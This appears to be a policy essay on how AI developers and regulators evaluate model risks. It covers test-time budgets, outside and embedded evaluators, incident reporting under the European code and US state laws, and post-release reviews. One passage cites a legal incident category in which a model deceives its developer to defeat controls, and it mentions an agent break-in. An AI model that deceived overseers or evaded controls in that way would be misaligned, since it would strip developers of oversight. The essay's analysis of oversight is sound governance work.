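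A wider list may also draw effort away from the gravest risks. Suppose, as a simple model, that a team that spends t days testing a domain has a 1 − e^(−t/40) chance of finding a serious danger there, if one exists. Sixty days on biological weapons give it a 78% chance. If the team moves ten of those days to an untested domain, its chance in biology falls by about 6 percentage points, to 71%, and its chance in the new domain rises from zero to 22%. The move is worthwhile unless the expected harm from an undetected danger in biology is more than about 3.5 times that from one in the new domain.

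A pandemic could easily be that much worse than most other harms, so with a fixed budget the objection is often right. But a law can require a larger budget. The code gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Developers could also start with a quick test in a new domain and test more thoroughly only if the result is worrying. Ziosi and colleagues point to existing classifications of harm for chatbots, mental health and deepfakes, which regulators could use to choose those first tests.

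### Dividing the work among outside evaluators

No single group has the skills to test everything, so outside evaluators could divide the domains among themselves. One might take biology, another manipulation and another image generation, and each would publish on a schedule. The code already supports part of this. It generally requires independent testing of each systemic risk, and after release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model. A developer normally can't delay the evaluators' publications by more than 30 working days.

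This plan's weakness is that each domain would depend on one group's judgement. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over a threshold, for example, would have stayed hidden if only one of them had made the assessment. If each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding a danger, there is a 91% chance that at least one of two working independently on the same domain will find it. If they cover separate domains instead, the chance in each is only 70%. It would make sense to assign two groups to each of the gravest risks and one to each of the others.

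Some domains might attract no outside evaluator. The code allows a developer to proceed without one if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account. Public funding for neglected subjects would help more than another duty on developers, because developers can't hire evaluators if nobody has the expertise.

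### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. The main example of this arrangement is OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and three other organisations. Embedded evaluators can see models the company never releases, read training records and notice when a team drops a test without announcing it. They could have asked about the photo editor while engineers were still building it.

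An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to embarrass it, and people who share an office with engineers for months may start to see problems as the engineers do. The code addresses part of this by defining an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An embedded team that relied on the developer's fees might not meet that standard. A public fund could pay the evaluators, and a regulator could choose and rotate them.

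What embedded evaluators are allowed to examine matters as much as their independence. If the developer sets the questions, they will mostly test the subjects already on its list more thoroughly. A contract could instead reserve a fifth of their time for subjects they choose and allow them to publish that the company refused a request.

### Learning from incidents

Incident reports can add a harm to the list after testers have missed it, and the European code is designed to make this happen. Signatories must report incidents that seriously harm someone's physical or mental health, or that infringe legal duties protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. They must then consider incidents and near misses when they next identify risks. The developer's next assessment could therefore include the harm from large numbers of sexualised images, even though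 the developer had dismissed that risk before release.

The American laws don't complete this loop for unlisted harms. In California and New York, an incident generally counts only if it causes death, bodily injury, or the harm described in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to defeat controls, outside a test meant to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent break-in that injures nobody, like the July attack on Hugging Face, would probably count only under that exception. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois only make developers report the same narrow set of incidents faster.

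Even a broad duty to report applies only after somebody has been harmed. Slow harms are also hard to report because they have no obvious date or single cause. A developer may never learn that its chatbot contributed to a user's isolation, and may prefer not to find out if a report could lead to a lawsuit. The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should help a little. Regulators could also accept reports from doctors, schools and victims' groups, who are more likely to notice harms of this kind. That would bring in many weak or mistaken reports, so regulators would need enough staff to sort them.

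### Reviewing a model after release

A developer could also repeat its risk assessment once people are using the model. Under the code, signatories must update their reports when a model's tools, abilities or uses change materially. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. They must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, is no riskier than one already assessed, or will have a more capable successor within a month.

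SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. The hypothetical company could treat its photo editor as a minor feature of an existing chatbot and publish no new report. A better rule would require a new review whenever a model gains the ability to produce a new kind of output or edit material that users upload, however small the change to the model itself.

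Reviews take time, and a developer that releases several models a year may spend much of that time reassessing models that customers are about to abandon. A review can also come too late to undo the harm. A company can withdraw a feature that runs on its own servers within hours, but it can't retrieve the pictures people have already shared. It also can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its parameters.
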